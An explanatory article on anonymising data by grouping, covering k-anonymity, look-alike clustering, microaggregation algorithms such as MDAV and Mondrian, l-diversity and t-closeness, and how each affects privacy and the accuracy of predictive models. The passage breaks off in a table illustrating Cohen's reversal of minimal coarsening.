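# Replacing sensitive features with group averages: anonymity and predictive accuracy

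## Anonymity by grouping and how predictive accuracy is measured

Anonymisation by grouping is a way of protecting people whose details appear in a dataset. The data holder sorts people into groups of some minimum size and replaces their individual values with one shared by the group, such as an age band or an average income. Many recipients want the grouped data to train a predictive model, which uses past cases to estimate an unknown outcome for a new one. Grouping removes detail, which often makes the model less accurate. The loss ranges from negligible to severe, and under some conditions a model trained on group averages predicts better than one trained on the raw data. Comparing these results takes care because researchers use the word "anonymity" for two different operations and test their models in different ways.

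### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a bank wants to predict its customers' card spending from their age, postcode and income. It has records of six (invented) people:

| Name | Age | Postcode | Income (thousands a year) | Spending (hundreds a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 31 | 02138 | 30 | 15 |
| Ben | 34 | 02139 | 36 | 11 |
| Chloe | 38 | 02138 | 42 | 16 |
| David | 52 | 02141 | 60 | 22 |
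| Eva | 55 | 02142 | 66 | 27 |
| Farid | 58 | 02141 | 84 | 23 |

Deleting the first column does little to protect Ana's privacy. A neighbour who knows that she is 31 and lives in 02138 can find the only row that matches and read her income from it.

Individuals in real populations are also easy to identify. *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) gives figures for a city's voter list, which anyone could buy for twenty dollars and which held the names, addresses, birth dates and genders of 54,805 people. Birth date alone singled out 12% of them, birth date and gender 29%, birth date and five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode) 69%, and birth date and full postal code 97%. A buyer could match the list against medical records stripped of names. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, Sweeney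 had done something similar in 1997, when she used birth date, ZIP code and gender to find the health information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous data.

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used summary tables from the 1990 census to estimate that those same three facts probably make 87% of Americans unique, or 216 million of 248 million. With the county in place of the ZIP code, the share fell to 18%. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the ZIP-code analysis on the 2000 census and got 63%.

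An identifier is a column in the table, such as name or passport number, that singles out one person by itself. A quasi-identifier is an attribute, such as age or postcode, that identifies someone only in combination with others. The term sometimes refers to the whole combination. A sensitive feature is an input to the model whose value for each person should stay private, here income. In the privacy literature, the broader terms "sensitive attribute" and "confidential attribute" can also cover the outcome itself, such as a diagnosis.

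Samarati, in *Protecting Respondents' Identities in Microdata Release*, pointed out that which attributes count as quasi-identifiers can differ between recipients, because it depends on what outside records they have access to. The data holder also can't judge the risk one column at a time. Sweeney gives the example of a record of a black woman in ZIP code 60140, which looks harmless in a large Illinois database, but according to the 1990 census, only two black women lived in that town.

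### The 1998 definition

Samarati and Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, which required every combination of quasi-identifier values in a release to match at least k individuals in the outside world. No data holder can check this directly, because it would mean linking the release to every voter list and register in existence. Samarati and Sweeney therefore replaced it with a condition on the table alone, that each combination of quasi-identifier values in the table must occur there at least k times. Meeting this condition guarantees the original requirement if each person has only one row and the holder has correctly listed every attribute that outsiders could use for linking. *A-COMPASS* (2026) still applies the definition in the same form, to a table of ages, postcodes and energy use.

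Below, m is the minimum group size, K is the number of groups and n is the number of training cases. The term "m-anonymity" replaces the usual "k-anonymity" because papers on clustering use k for the number of groups. With n people in groups of at least m, there can be at most n/m groups. The six customers will form two groups of three, so n = 6, m = 3 and K = 2.

### Coarsening some columns, averaging others

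The classical way to reach m-anonymity changes the quasi-identifiers and leaves the sensitive values alone. Its main tool is coarsening, which Sweeney (2002) described as replacing a value with "a less specific but semantically consistent value". Privacy researchers call this "generalisation", a word that in machine learning means good performance on unseen data; only the second meaning applies below. Ten-year age bands and the loss of one postcode digit are enough for the bank's table:

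| Age | Postcode | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 0213* | 30 | 15 |
| 30–39 | 0213* | 36 | 11 |
| 30–39 | 0213* | 42 | 16 |
| 50–59 | 0214* | 60 | 22 |
| 50–59 | 0214* | 66 | 27 |
| 50–59 | 0214* | 84 | 23 |

Ana's neighbour now finds three rows that fit and cannot tell which is Ana's. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, state the guarantee as a chance of at most one in m of correctly re-identifying a record. The neighbour still learns that Ana earns 30, 36 or 42 thousand, and if all three people earned the same, she would know Ana's income.

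The other classical tool is suppression, the deletion of a record or value that cannot be protected otherwise. Samarati and Sweeney illustrated it with a table of eleven patients, including a widow whose record had no close match. To keep her record and still place every patient in a group of at least two, the data holder had to coarsen nearly every column. One solution removed ethnicity, turned birth dates into five-year bands, shortened ZIP codes and merged categories of marital status. With her record deleted, the holder only had to reduce birth dates to years. Samarati and Sweeney therefore preferred deletion, up to an agreed limit, because it affects single records while coarsening a column affects everyone. Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues (2021), in *k-Anonymity in Practice*, distinguish this record suppression from cell suppression, which blanks out single entries and keeps the rest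 of the row.

Look-alike clustering works on the opposite columns. Javanmard and Mirrokni (2023), in *Anonymous Learning via Look-Alike Clustering*, borrowed the name from a marketing technique that predicts a user's interests from those of similar users. In their version the data holder replaces each person's sensitive features with the average over that person's cluster. Everything else, including the outcome, stays individual. If the bank uses the same two groups as before, the first income becomes (30 + 36 + 42)/3 = 36 and the second (60 + 66 + 84)/3 = 70:

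| Age | Postcode | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 02138 | 36 | 15 |
| 34 | 02139 | 36 | 11 |
| 38 | 02138 | 36 | 16 |
| 52 | 02141 | 70 | 22 |
| 55 | 02142 | 70 | 27 |
| 58 | 02141 | 70 | 23 |

The two releases protect against different people. Coarsening is meant to stop an outsider who knows Ana's age and postcode from finding her record, but whoever trains the model still receives every exact income. Look-alike clustering is meant to keep individual incomes from that trainer, whom Javanmard and Mirrokni call the learner. The outsider can find Ana's row in the second release as easily as in the original and will learn her exact spending, but the income in that row is her group's average.

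Javanmard and Mirrokni say that their method offers m-anonymity when every cluster has at least m members. This is true of the sensitive columns, where at least m people share each released value. But with age and postcode as quasi-identifiers, every row of the look-alike table is still unique, so by the 1998 definition the table is only 1-anonymous. Javanmard and Mirrokni also assume that the clusters themselves reveal no sensitive information, for instance because the data holder formed them from non-sensitive features.

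Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez note that a data holder can also reach classical m-anonymity by averaging the quasi-identifiers within each group, a method called microaggregation. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then all have an age of about 34. The difference that matters for privacy, and later for accuracy, is which columns the holder averages and which ones the model relies on.

### Prediction risk, overfitting and regularisation

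The training data are the cases, with known outcomes, from which a procedure computes a model. The test data are further cases that the researcher holds back in order to check the predictions. For a numerical outcome the usual yardstick is the prediction risk, the expected squared error on a new case:

Risk = E[(y − ŷ)²],

where y is the true outcome and ŷ the prediction. Part of any outcome is noise that the features do not determine, and no model can push the risk below the variance of that noise. Researchers estimate the risk by averaging squared errors over test cases.

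Say the bank has two new customers. Gita is 33, earns 31 and turns out to spend 12. Hugo is 54, earns 65 and turns out to spend 21. One model predicts that each person will spend as much as the training customer with the nearest income, which gives 15 for Gita (Ana's figure) and 27 for Hugo (Eva's). A second model predicts the average spending of the person's group, which is 14 for the younger group and 24 for the older. A third averages the first two predictions.

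| Model | Mean squared error, six training customers | Mean squared error, two new customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest income | 0 | 22.5 |
| Midpoint | 1.2 | 13.3 |
| Group average | 4.7 | 6.5 |

The nearest-income model reproduces its training data perfectly but makes the worst predictions for the newcomers. It overfits, meaning that it follows accidents of the training cases, such as Eva's unusually high spending, that do not recur in new ones. Regularisation restricts a model so that it follows its training data less closely. In this example, the restriction is a pull towards the group average, and predictions improve as the pull gets stronger.

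That depends on the numbers. If Gita had spent 15 and Hugo 27, the nearest-income model would have made no error, and the group averages would have had a mean squared error of 5. Making predictions within a group more alike improves accuracy when the differences inside the group are mostly noise, and reduces it when they carry real information about the outcome. Javanmard and Mirrokni explain the gains from look-alike clustering similarly. Replacing incomes with averages removes the variation inside each cluster from the training data, so the model cannot overfit to it.

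Most studies on real datasets predict a category, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and report different measures. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted members of a class who belong to it) and recall (the share of actual members whom the model identifies). Accuracy and F1 both equal 1 when every prediction is correct.

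### Raw or anonymised new cases

When a model trained on anonymised records is used to make predictions for new people, their data can also be anonymised or left unchanged. This choice can change the result more than anonymising the training data does. For example, a straight line fitted to the look-alike table to predict spending from income passes through the two group averages, 14 at an income of 36 and 24 at an income of 70. Given Gita's and Hugo's real incomes, 31 and 65, the line predicts spending of about 12.5 for her and 22.5 for him, with a mean squared error of 1.3. Given their groups' average incomes, it predicts 14 and 24, and the error rises to 6.5. With the other spending figures, 15 and 27, using the group averages gives the smaller error.

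Published studies differ on whether to anonymise the test data as well as the training data. Javanmard and Mirrokni averaged only the training data and computed the risk on new cases with their real features. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models*, also wanted a model that accepts new data unchanged. They gave every group the values of one actual record from it, so that training and test data would have the same format, and they criticised an earlier method for requiring users to recode each new case. Slijepčević and colleagues anonymised whole datasets before comparing models on the usual split into training and test cases, so the test inputs were coarse as well. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, applied the training set's coarsening levels to the test set for consistency.

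Lange, Vidanage and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data*, measured the arrangements side by side. On four datasets about credit, income, diabetes and employment they coarsened or deleted a third or two thirds of the values in each column, at random, and trained a standard decision-tree method. They then tried several ways of preparing the anonymised values. The most successful overall replaced a numerical range with its midpoint and a broad category with the likeliest original values. The average F1 scores were:

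| Training data | New cases | No preparation | Best overall preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.77 | – |
| Anonymised | Original | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Original | Anonymised | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Anonymised | Anonymised | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The setting imitates users who each choose how much to reveal. It does not enforce m-anonymity, so the figures do not measure how much any given m reduces predictive accuracy. They show how much of an apparent loss can come from mismatched data formats. When only the training data were anonymised, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.42, and preparation brought it back to 0.74. The anonymised data evidently still held most of the information, but in a form the model could not connect with exact values.

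Group averages avoid the crudest version of this problem because an average income is still a number. Some mismatch remains, since the bank's look-alike table contains only two incomes, 36 and 70, while new customers may have any income.

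## How the groups are formed

A person can sort the bank's six customers into two groups by eye, but a data holder with thousands of records and a dozen attributes needs a procedure for assigning records to groups. The less alike the members of a group are, the more detail the released data loses.

### The optimisation problem

*t-Closeness through Microaggregation* (2015) gives the sum of squared errors (SSE) as a common measure of the detail that microaggregation loses. If x is a record written as a list of numbers and c_j is the mean of group G_j, the task is to find the groups that minimise

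SSE = Σ_j Σ_{x in G_j} ‖x − c_j‖², with |G_j| ≥ m for every group.

The term ‖x − c_j‖² is the squared distance between a record x and its group's mean c_j, calculated by summing the squared differences over all attributes. Microaggregation sets a minimum group size and leaves the number of groups open, whereas standard clustering methods such as k-means fix the number of groups and let their sizes vary.

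Distances depend on units, so data holders usually rescale the attributes first. Otherwise, income in pounds would far outweigh age in years. Categories have no obvious distance between them. Wei, Benson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Optimization-Based Anonymization of Structured Data for Machine Learning Application* that subtracting the first category from the seventh gives no useful number. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2006), in *Utility-Based Anonymization for Privacy Preservation with Less Information Loss*, address this with a hierarchy, such as towns within counties within countries. The penalty for putting two towns in one group is the share of all towns that lie in the smallest region containing both.

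No group needs more than 2m − 1 members. Suppose a group has 2m or more, and the data holder splits it into parts A and B with at least m members each. Then

SSE(A) + SSE(B) = SSE(A and B together) − (|A||B| / (|A| + |B|)) ‖c_A − c_B‖².

The subtracted term is never negative, so the split either reduces the loss or leaves it unchanged. For example, the bank's six incomes have a mean of 53 and an SSE of 2,118 as a single group. Splitting them into the two groups of three, with means of 36 and 70, cuts the SSE to 384. The data holder can keep splitting until every group has between m and 2m − 1 members, when any further split would leave a group with fewer than m members. *Faster optimal univariate microgaggregation* (Stamm and Schaub, 2024) shows that for a single attribute the same holds for several other measures of loss, including the sum of absolute errors.

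### Easy for one attribute, hard for several

With a single attribute, there is always a best grouping in which each group is a consecutive run of the sorted values, so only groupings of this kind need to be compared. For 30 people divided into two groups, this leaves 29 possibilities instead of more than 500 million.

A computer can then build up the best grouping from the bottom of the list. Let T(j) be the lowest possible loss for the first j people. The last group among them has some size s between m and 2m − 1, so T(j) is the smallest value of

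T(j − s) + (loss of a group made of the last s people)

over all permitted s. Hansen and Mukherjee, in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Optimal Microaggregation*, gave an efficient exact method for this one-attribute problem. The running time of earlier exact methods grew in proportion to m times n, and Stamm and Schaub reduced this to n alone for sorted data.

Records with two or more attributes have no natural order, and Oganian and Domingo-Ferrer (2001) showed that finding the best grouping is then NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of records. LeFevre, DeWitt and Ramakrishnan (2006) report in *Mondrian Multidimensional K-Anonymity* that finding the best way to coarsen data into multidimensional ranges is also NP-hard.

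Theorists have looked for fast algorithms that provably come close to the best grouping, mostly for a slightly different problem called minimum-size clustering or "r-gather". In this problem, each group must have at least m members, and the goal is to make the largest radius as small as possible. According to *Geometric Hashing in MPC with Applications to Clustering and Stochastic Embeddings* (2026), Armon found an algorithm that works for any measure of distance and produces groups whose largest radius is at most three times the minimum. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

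More recent work deals with very large datasets. *Massively Parallel and Dynamic Algorithms for Minimum Size Clustering* (2021) covers data that are spread over many machines and data that keep changing. *Geometric Hashing in MPC* gives a parallel method that needs very few rounds of communication and forms groups whose radius is within a factor proportional to log log log n of the best possible, where n is the number of records. For a billion records, that factor is between 2 and 3 times a constant.

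These guarantees do little to ensure accurate averages. A bound on the largest radius limits how far anyone can be from the centre of their group, but a single isolated person can make that radius large, and every other group may then be equally wide without increasing the largest radius. For squared error, data holders rely on heuristics, which usually find a good grouping quickly but do not guarantee the best one.

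### MDAV, worked by hand

Domingo-Ferrer and Mateo-Sanz (2002), in *Practical data-oriented microaggregation for statistical disclosure control*, proposed heuristics of this kind. MDAV, short for "maximum distance to average vector", grew out of their work and is now one of the best-known methods. It starts with the outliers, which are the hardest records to place:

1. Average all records that do not yet have a group, and find the record farthest from that average. Group it with its m − 1 nearest neighbours.
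2. Find the remaining record farthest from the one that started step 1, and group it with its own m − 1 nearest neighbours.
3. Repeat while at least 3m records remain.
4. If between 2m and 3m − 1 records are left, group the one farthest from their average with its m − 1 nearest neighbours and put the rest together. If fewer than 2m are left, they form the last group.

Suppose the bank adds three customers, Iris, Jonas and Kira, and wants to average two quasi-identifiers, age and years at the current address, with m = 3. Both are measured in years, so the bank does not rescale them. The average customer is 45 and has lived at their current address for 11 years.

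| Customer | Age | Years at address | Squared distance from the average | Released age | Released years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 31 | 2 | 277 | 34.3 | 3.3 |
| Ben | 34 | 5 | 157 | 34.3 | 3.3 |
| Chloe | 38 | 3 | 113 | 34.3 | 3.3 |
| Iris | 44 | 7 | 17 | 45.7 | 7.7 |
| Jonas | 45 | 10 | 1 | 45.7 | 7.7 |
| Kira | 48 | 6 | 34 | 45.7 | 7.7 |
| David | 52 | 20 | 130 | 55 | 22 |
| Eva | 55 | 24 | 269 | 55 | 22 |
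| Farid | 58 | 22 | 290 | 55 | 22 |

Farid is farthest from the average. He forms a group with his nearest neighbours, Eva (squared distance 13) and David (40). Ana is farthest from Farid, and she forms the second group with her nearest neighbours, Ben (18) and Chloe (50). The remaining three, Iris, Jonas and Kira, form the last group. The SSE is 73, compared with 1,288 if all nine shared one average. No other grouping has a lower SSE.

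MDAV isn't always this successful, because nearly all its groups have exactly m members. If m is 3 and the data contain four people aged 30 and five aged 60, the best grouping separates the two ages and loses no information. MDAV instead groups three people aged 30, then three aged 60. The remaining 30-year-old and two 60-year-olds form the last group, and all three receive an age of 50.

### Nearest neighbours and merging

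Nearest-neighbour grouping is simpler. The data holder picks a record, often at random, groups it with its m − 1 nearest neighbours, and repeats this with the remaining records. When fewer than m records remain, each joins the closest existing group. The early groups are compact, but later ones can be scattered because they are formed from the records left over.

Xu and colleagues start with each record as its own group and build larger groups by merging. Each group smaller than m merges with whichever other group would increase the loss least, and any group that reaches 2m or more records splits. They measure loss for a numerical attribute as the width of the group's range divided by the attribute's full range, and the data holder can give more weight to attributes that matter for the later analysis.

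The method also allows two people with identical attributes to be placed in different groups. In an example with six people and m = 3, two of them are 30 and live in ZIP code 53711. The best grouping that keeps these two together has age ranges 8 and 5 years wide. Separating them narrows the ranges to 6 and 2 years, but spreads out one group's ZIP codes.

Another of their examples shows that larger groups don't always lose more information. Six records plotted on a plane form two loose clusters of three. Grouping them in pairs puts one record from each cluster into the same pair, and the widths of the ranges, added up over all records, total 190. Two groups of three offer stronger anonymity and reduce the total to 150. A good method would choose the groups of three even if the data holder only required groups of at least two (m = 2), but a method that aimed for the smallest permitted groups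 would choose the pairs.

### Mondrian and its median cuts

Mondrian, the method of LeFevre and colleagues, works from the top down, starting with all records in one group. It picks the attribute whose range in the group is widest relative to its range in the whole dataset, cuts the group in two at that attribute's median, and repeats the process on each half. It stops splitting a group when any further cut would leave fewer than m records on one side. With two attributes, the cuts divide the plane into rectangles, like a Piet Mondrian painting.

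For the nine customers, both attributes start with their full range, so they tie and the method splits on age, the first on the list. The median is 45. Ana, Ben, Chloe, Iris and Jonas fall on one side, and Kira, David, Eva and Farid on the other. Neither group is large enough to split again. The SSE is 445, six times as high as with MDAV, mostly because Kira, who has lived at her address for six years, shares a group with three people who have lived at theirs for at least twenty.

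*A Framework for Efficient Data Anonymization* (2009) illustrates the same weakness with an example using ages, weights and a minimum group size of four, where Mondrian can make only one cut. The paper instead proposes running a winding path, called a Hilbert curve, through the whole space of attribute values. Records close together on the path also have similar attributes, so the data holder can sort the records by their position on it and group them as if they had only one attribute.

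Mondrian's advantage over MDAV is speed. MDAV compares each record it starts from with all those still ungrouped, so its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of records, while Mondrian only needs to find medians. The data holder can release a Mondrian group's values as either ranges or averages. In *Ordinal, Continuous and Heterogeneous k-Anonymity Through Microaggregation*, Domingo-Ferrer and Torra (2005) argued for averages when the attribute is continuous, because ranges make it lose its numerical meaning.

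### Optimal Lattice Anonymization

MDAV and Mondrian form groups directly, whereas Optimal Lattice Anonymization, which El Emam and colleagues published in 2009, chooses how coarse to make each column, which determines the groups. As Slijepčević and colleagues describe it, the data holder first sets the permitted levels of detail for every attribute. For the bank's original six customers, age might be exact, given as a ten-year band or removed, and postcode might be given in full, cut to its first four digits or removed. The nine combinations form a lattice, with the original table at the bottom and the table without ages or postcodes at the top.

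The search is quick because a table that is m-anonymous remains so when coarsened, and a table that fails still fails when refined. The algorithm therefore starts halfway up the lattice. With m = 3, three checks settle all nine combinations. Ten-year bands with four-digit postcodes pass, so all three coarser combinations pass too. Exact ages without postcodes fail, as do full postcodes without ages, so the three remaining combinations also fail.

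Among the combinations that pass, the algorithm keeps those in which no column can be made finer without failing, then picks the one with the lowest loss. The usual measure of loss scores each record by the number of records that look the same, including itself, so a group of ten adds 100 to the total. Deleted records also add to the loss. The result is optimal only for the levels and the measure that the data holder chose. The algorithm also has to make every age in the table equally coarse, even where there are enough similar records to keep more detail.

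### Why distances lose meaning as attributes multiply

All of these methods depend on finding people who resemble each other. *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Aggarwal, 2005) argues that this becomes impossible when there are many quasi-identifiers.

His first argument concerns coarsening. Suppose the data holder reduces every attribute to just two ranges, above and below the median. With d independent attributes, there are 2^d possible combinations, and a randomly chosen person has a given one with probability x = (1/2)^d. If N people are in the data and at least one of them has that combination, the probability that someone else has it too is

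1 − N x (1 − x)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − x)^N).

For 300 million people, roughly the population of the United States, the formula gives 99.9% with 25 attributes, 13% with 30 and 0.4% with 35. For six billion people and 35 attributes, it gives 8%. Most people then cannot be placed in even a group of two, although the release contains only one yes-or-no fact per attribute.

Clustering can form groups of any shape, so Aggarwal treated it separately. If records with d attributes are scattered evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a record's squared distance from one corner is a sum of d independent terms. Its average grows in proportion to d, but its spread grows only in proportion to √d. The distance itself is therefore typically about √(d/3), with a spread that stays near a quarter. Typical distances are about 1 with three attributes and about 10 with 300, give or take a quarter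 in both cases. With 300 attributes, the nearest record is almost as far away as the farthest, so averaging a person's record with its nearest neighbour blurs the values nearly as much as averaging it with a record chosen at random.

Aggarwal also tested this on simulated data. In one experiment, he generated 10,000 clustered records and again split each attribute into two ranges. More clusters made anonymity easier to achieve, but with over 45 attributes almost every record was unique. In another, he simulated purchases of up to 100 products. Once an outsider might know roughly 50 to 60 of them, even the closest pairs of customers were more than half as far apart as the most distant pair.

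Aggarwal concluded that anyone holding data with many attributes must either delete most of it or give up the desired anonymity. That depends on how many attributes need protection. If outsiders can only know age, postcode and gender, the problem has three dimensions, however many other columns the table contains. Real attributes are also correlated, which makes people more alike than they would be if the attributes were independent. Aggarwal's measure of loss also counts every attribute equally, whereas a predictive model may need only a few.

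### Grouping with the prediction task in mind

If the data holder knows what the recipients want to predict, it can form groups that preserve the relevant differences and lose others. *Towards Application-Oriented Data Anonymization* (Xiong and Rangachari, 2008) does this by weighting features. For example, a study of where lymphoma patients live needs precise postcodes but not ages, so postcode gets a weight of one and age a weight of zero. A modified version of the Mondrian algorithm then uses these weights to choose where to split the data.

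Other methods take their guidance from the outcomes in the data. An early one, by Iyengar in 2002, penalised each record whose outcome differed from the majority in its group. Later methods mostly use information gain, a measure of how much a cut reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The uncertainty in a group is its entropy,

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of members with outcome c. The gain is the entropy before the cut minus the average entropy of the parts, weighted by their size. Take eight borrowers, four of whom default. Their entropy is 1 bit. If a cut by age leaves two defaulters in each half, the entropy stays at 1 and the gain is zero. If a cut by existing debt puts all four defaulters in the same half, both halves have zero entropy and the gain is 1 bit. Both cuts produce groups of four, so they offer the same anonymity, but only the cut by debt produces groups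 that help a model predict default.

Fung, Wang and Yu built this into a top-down method. It starts with all attributes at their coarsest and refines them step by step, preferring refinements that gain the most information for the least loss of anonymity. LeFevre and colleagues did the same for Mondrian. Their version, which Slijepčević and colleagues call InfoGain Mondrian, chooses cuts by information gain instead of by the widest range. Goldsteen and colleagues use a trained model's predictions in place of the true outcomes.

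Daga and Ramu (2026) measured how much it helps to use the outcome to guide the splits. Their paper, *VeriX-Anon*, is mainly about how a company can check that a cloud provider it pays to anonymise its data did so properly. A dishonest provider might save computing time by ignoring the outcome, so they compared splitting with and without it. In the target-driven version, the provider considers cutting each attribute at its median and picks the cut that most reduces the variance of the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. For the eight borrowers, the cut by debt would reduce the variance from 0.25 to 0. Splitting stops when a group has fewer than 4m members or all its members have the same outcome. The provider then replaces each value with the range found in the group, and the recipient uses the midpoint of that range. The "blind" version instead cuts a randomly chosen attribute at its median.

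Daga and Ramu ran both versions on samples of 5,000 records from seven datasets, with eleven values of m from 2 to 30, and computed F1 scores on a held-out fifth of the records. The averages over all values of m were:

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Target-driven F1 | Blind F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Income above $50,000 | 0.601 | 0.444 | 0.157 |
| Bank Marketing | Customer takes out a term deposit | 0.381 | 0.019 | 0.362 |
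| Diabetes | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.069 | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Electricity | Rise in the electricity price | 0.773 | 0.698 | 0.075 |
| Nomao | Two records describe the same place | 0.883 | 0.743 | 0.140 |
| Credit Default | Default on the next payment | 0.549 | 0.373 | 0.176 |
| MagicTelescope | Gamma ray or other particle | 0.802 | 0.621 | 0.181 |

Target-driven splitting scored higher in 71 of the 77 comparisons. The other six were ties on the diabetes data, where both versions had an F1 of zero once m reached 10. On the income data, F1 fell from 0.638 at m = 2 to 0.598 at m = 30 with target-driven splitting, and from 0.503 to 0.375 with blind splitting.

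Nomao bears on Aggarwal's argument because Daga and Ramu treated all 118 of its attributes as quasi-identifiers. An F1 of 0.883 suggests that groups can be very broad on most attributes and still differ in ways that help prediction. Even blind splitting reached 0.743, while a model that always predicted "same place" would score about 0.45.

The differences probably overstate the advantage over a standard method. Cutting random attributes is a weaker strategy than cutting the attribute with the widest range, as Mondrian does, and the blind results come from a single random seed. Daga and Ramu also don't state whether the held-out records were anonymised in the same way. If they were, their own outcomes affected which groups they were put in, which would inflate the target-driven scores. Using outcomes to form groups can also bias a regression fitted to the averages.

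Target-driven splits can also reduce privacy. Xiong and Rangachari warn that when the outcome is itself sensitive, such as a diagnosis, groups with uniform outcomes make it harder to keep secret. The splits on the diabetes data favour such groups, which reveal the outcome of everyone in them.

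## What the anonymity guarantee protects and what it leaves exposed

M-anonymity only limits how well an outsider can match people to records, so a group whose members all have the same outcome can still satisfy it. An outsider may still learn other things, depending on the values inside the group, other releases about the same people, and how the data holder formed the groups.

### The one-in-m bound

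Suppose Ana's neighbour finds s rows in the bank's coarsened table that fit Ana's age and postcode, where s is at least m. If the neighbour has no reason to prefer one row, each is Ana's with probability 1/s, so

P(correct match) = 1/s ≤ 1/m.

For the bank's table, that is one in three. An outsider who tries to match everybody does no better. If she randomly assigns the s people in a group to its s rows, each match is correct with probability 1/s, so she can expect s × 1/s = 1 correct match per group. Over K groups she can expect K correct matches, which is at most n/m. For the bank's six customers, she can expect two.

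Like the 1998 definition, the calculation relies on a complete list of quasi-identifiers and on one row per person. If Ana had three rows, those rows alone could form a group of three. The calculation also assumes that the neighbour knows nothing else that distinguishes the rows. If she knows that Ana works part-time, she can guess that the lowest of the three incomes is Ana's, with a better than one-in-three chance of being right. *A-COMPASS* lists this as the background-knowledge attack.

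Even a complete list is not enough if the data holder protects only some combinations of the attributes on it. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) examines data that Harvard and MIT released on 476,532 students who took courses on the online platform EdX. The universities aimed for groups of at least five students with matching values on each of 17 combinations of attributes. Sixteen combined a student's gender, birth year and country with enrolment and forum posts in one particular course, and the other was the full list of courses the student had enrolled in. But 33,925 students were unique on all these attributes together. Many students had left their gender, birth year or education blank, which makes a match less certain. When Cohen counted a blank as compatible with any value, 9,125 were still unique.

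Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month's access to a LinkedIn search tool and looked for 135 students with distinctive sets of course certificates. He re-identified three, with an estimated confidence of 90–95%. The matches revealed that each had failed to complete at least one course. The success rate was low, but the search needed no special skill.

### Identity, attribute and membership disclosure

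Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez distinguish three kinds of disclosure. In identity disclosure, an outsider finds out which record belongs to a person. In attribute disclosure, she learns a person's sensitive value, exactly or approximately, whether or not she has found the person's record. In membership disclosure, she learns that the person's data were in the dataset.

The one-in-m bound covers only identity disclosure. *A-COMPASS* gives an example from a table of household energy use. Two people aged 36 share a shortened postcode, and both used 4,800 kilowatt-hours in a year. Anyone who knows one of them can learn that person's usage without knowing which row is theirs, which is called a homogeneity attack.

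The m-anonymity guarantee also doesn't hide membership, meaning whether a person is in the dataset. If the bank's table has no group that fits a person's age and postcode, that person is not a customer. A census includes everyone, so membership reveals nothing, but being in a table of patients with one disease reveals the diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez consider attribute disclosure the most serious of the three kinds of disclosure, because the other two do harm mostly by leading to it.

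### l-diversity and t-closeness

Researchers have tried to prevent attribute disclosure by adding conditions on the sensitive values. l-diversity requires every group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of each sensitive attribute. The simplest version requires l different values, and a stricter one sets a minimum entropy. A group of ten in which nine people have cancer and one has flu contains two different values, but its entropy is only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

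Values in a group can differ and still be close together. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez point out that a group with four very similar incomes discloses more than one with three widely spread incomes, although the first group scores higher on l-diversity. Skewed data cause another problem, which they illustrate with a medical table where 1% of people have a disease and one group is half positive and half negative. That group is as diverse as possible, yet an outsider who works out that someone is in it can raise their estimate of that person's chance of having the disease from 1% to 50%.

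t-closeness deals with this case by comparing each group with the whole table. The distribution of the sensitive attribute in the group must lie within a distance t of its distribution in the full dataset. For a yes-or-no attribute, the distance can simply be the difference between the two percentages. The half-positive group is then 0.49 away from the table, and a limit of t = 0.1 would forbid any group with more than 11% positive. For incomes, a common choice is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the values of one distribution to turn it into the other.

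The condition assumes that the distribution in the whole table is harmless. If everyone in the table has the disease, the table discloses each person's diagnosis even when t = 0. In a table of companies, the highest turnover may identify a well-known market leader.

t-closeness also has a direct cost for prediction. At t = 0, every group contains the same mix of sensitive values, so the coarsened ages and postcodes carry no information about them. If the sensitive attribute is also the outcome, such as a diagnosis, a model can learn nothing from those columns. A larger t lets the model learn a relationship between age and disease, but an outsider can then apply the same relationship to a neighbour.

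### Repeated releases

Suppose the bank also publishes a table of its mortgage customers. In the original table, Chloe's group has incomes of 30, 36 and 42. In the mortgage table, she shares an age band with Iris and Jonas, and the incomes are 42, 48 and 51. Both tables are 3-anonymous. But someone who knows Chloe's age and postcode, and that she has a mortgage, can look up both groups and infer that her income is 42, the only value in both.

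m-anonymity still holds when a data holder merges tables about different people. If the tables overlap, however, the guarantee can shrink to a group of one, and there is no formula for predicting how much protection will remain. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez accept this as a real weakness and therefore consider m-anonymity unsuitable for data that a holder repeatedly updates and releases.

Even deleting rows can break the formal condition. In the EdX data, Harvard and MIT had aimed for groups of five on certain combinations of features, including a student's list of courses, yet 245 students had a list that no one else shared. Cohen suspects that they formed these groups first and then deleted rows to protect other combinations. He regards this as a flaw in the definition more than a loss of privacy, since deletion by itself gives an outsider no new facts. A student who looks unique may have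 shared a course list with someone whose row was deleted.

### Reversing minimal coarsening

Cohen's main result concerns what an outsider can work out from the method of anonymisation. One of his examples has four people, two yes-or-no attributes and m = 2. Stars mark deleted values:

| Old | Rich | Released: old | Released: rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | * |
| No | No | No | No |
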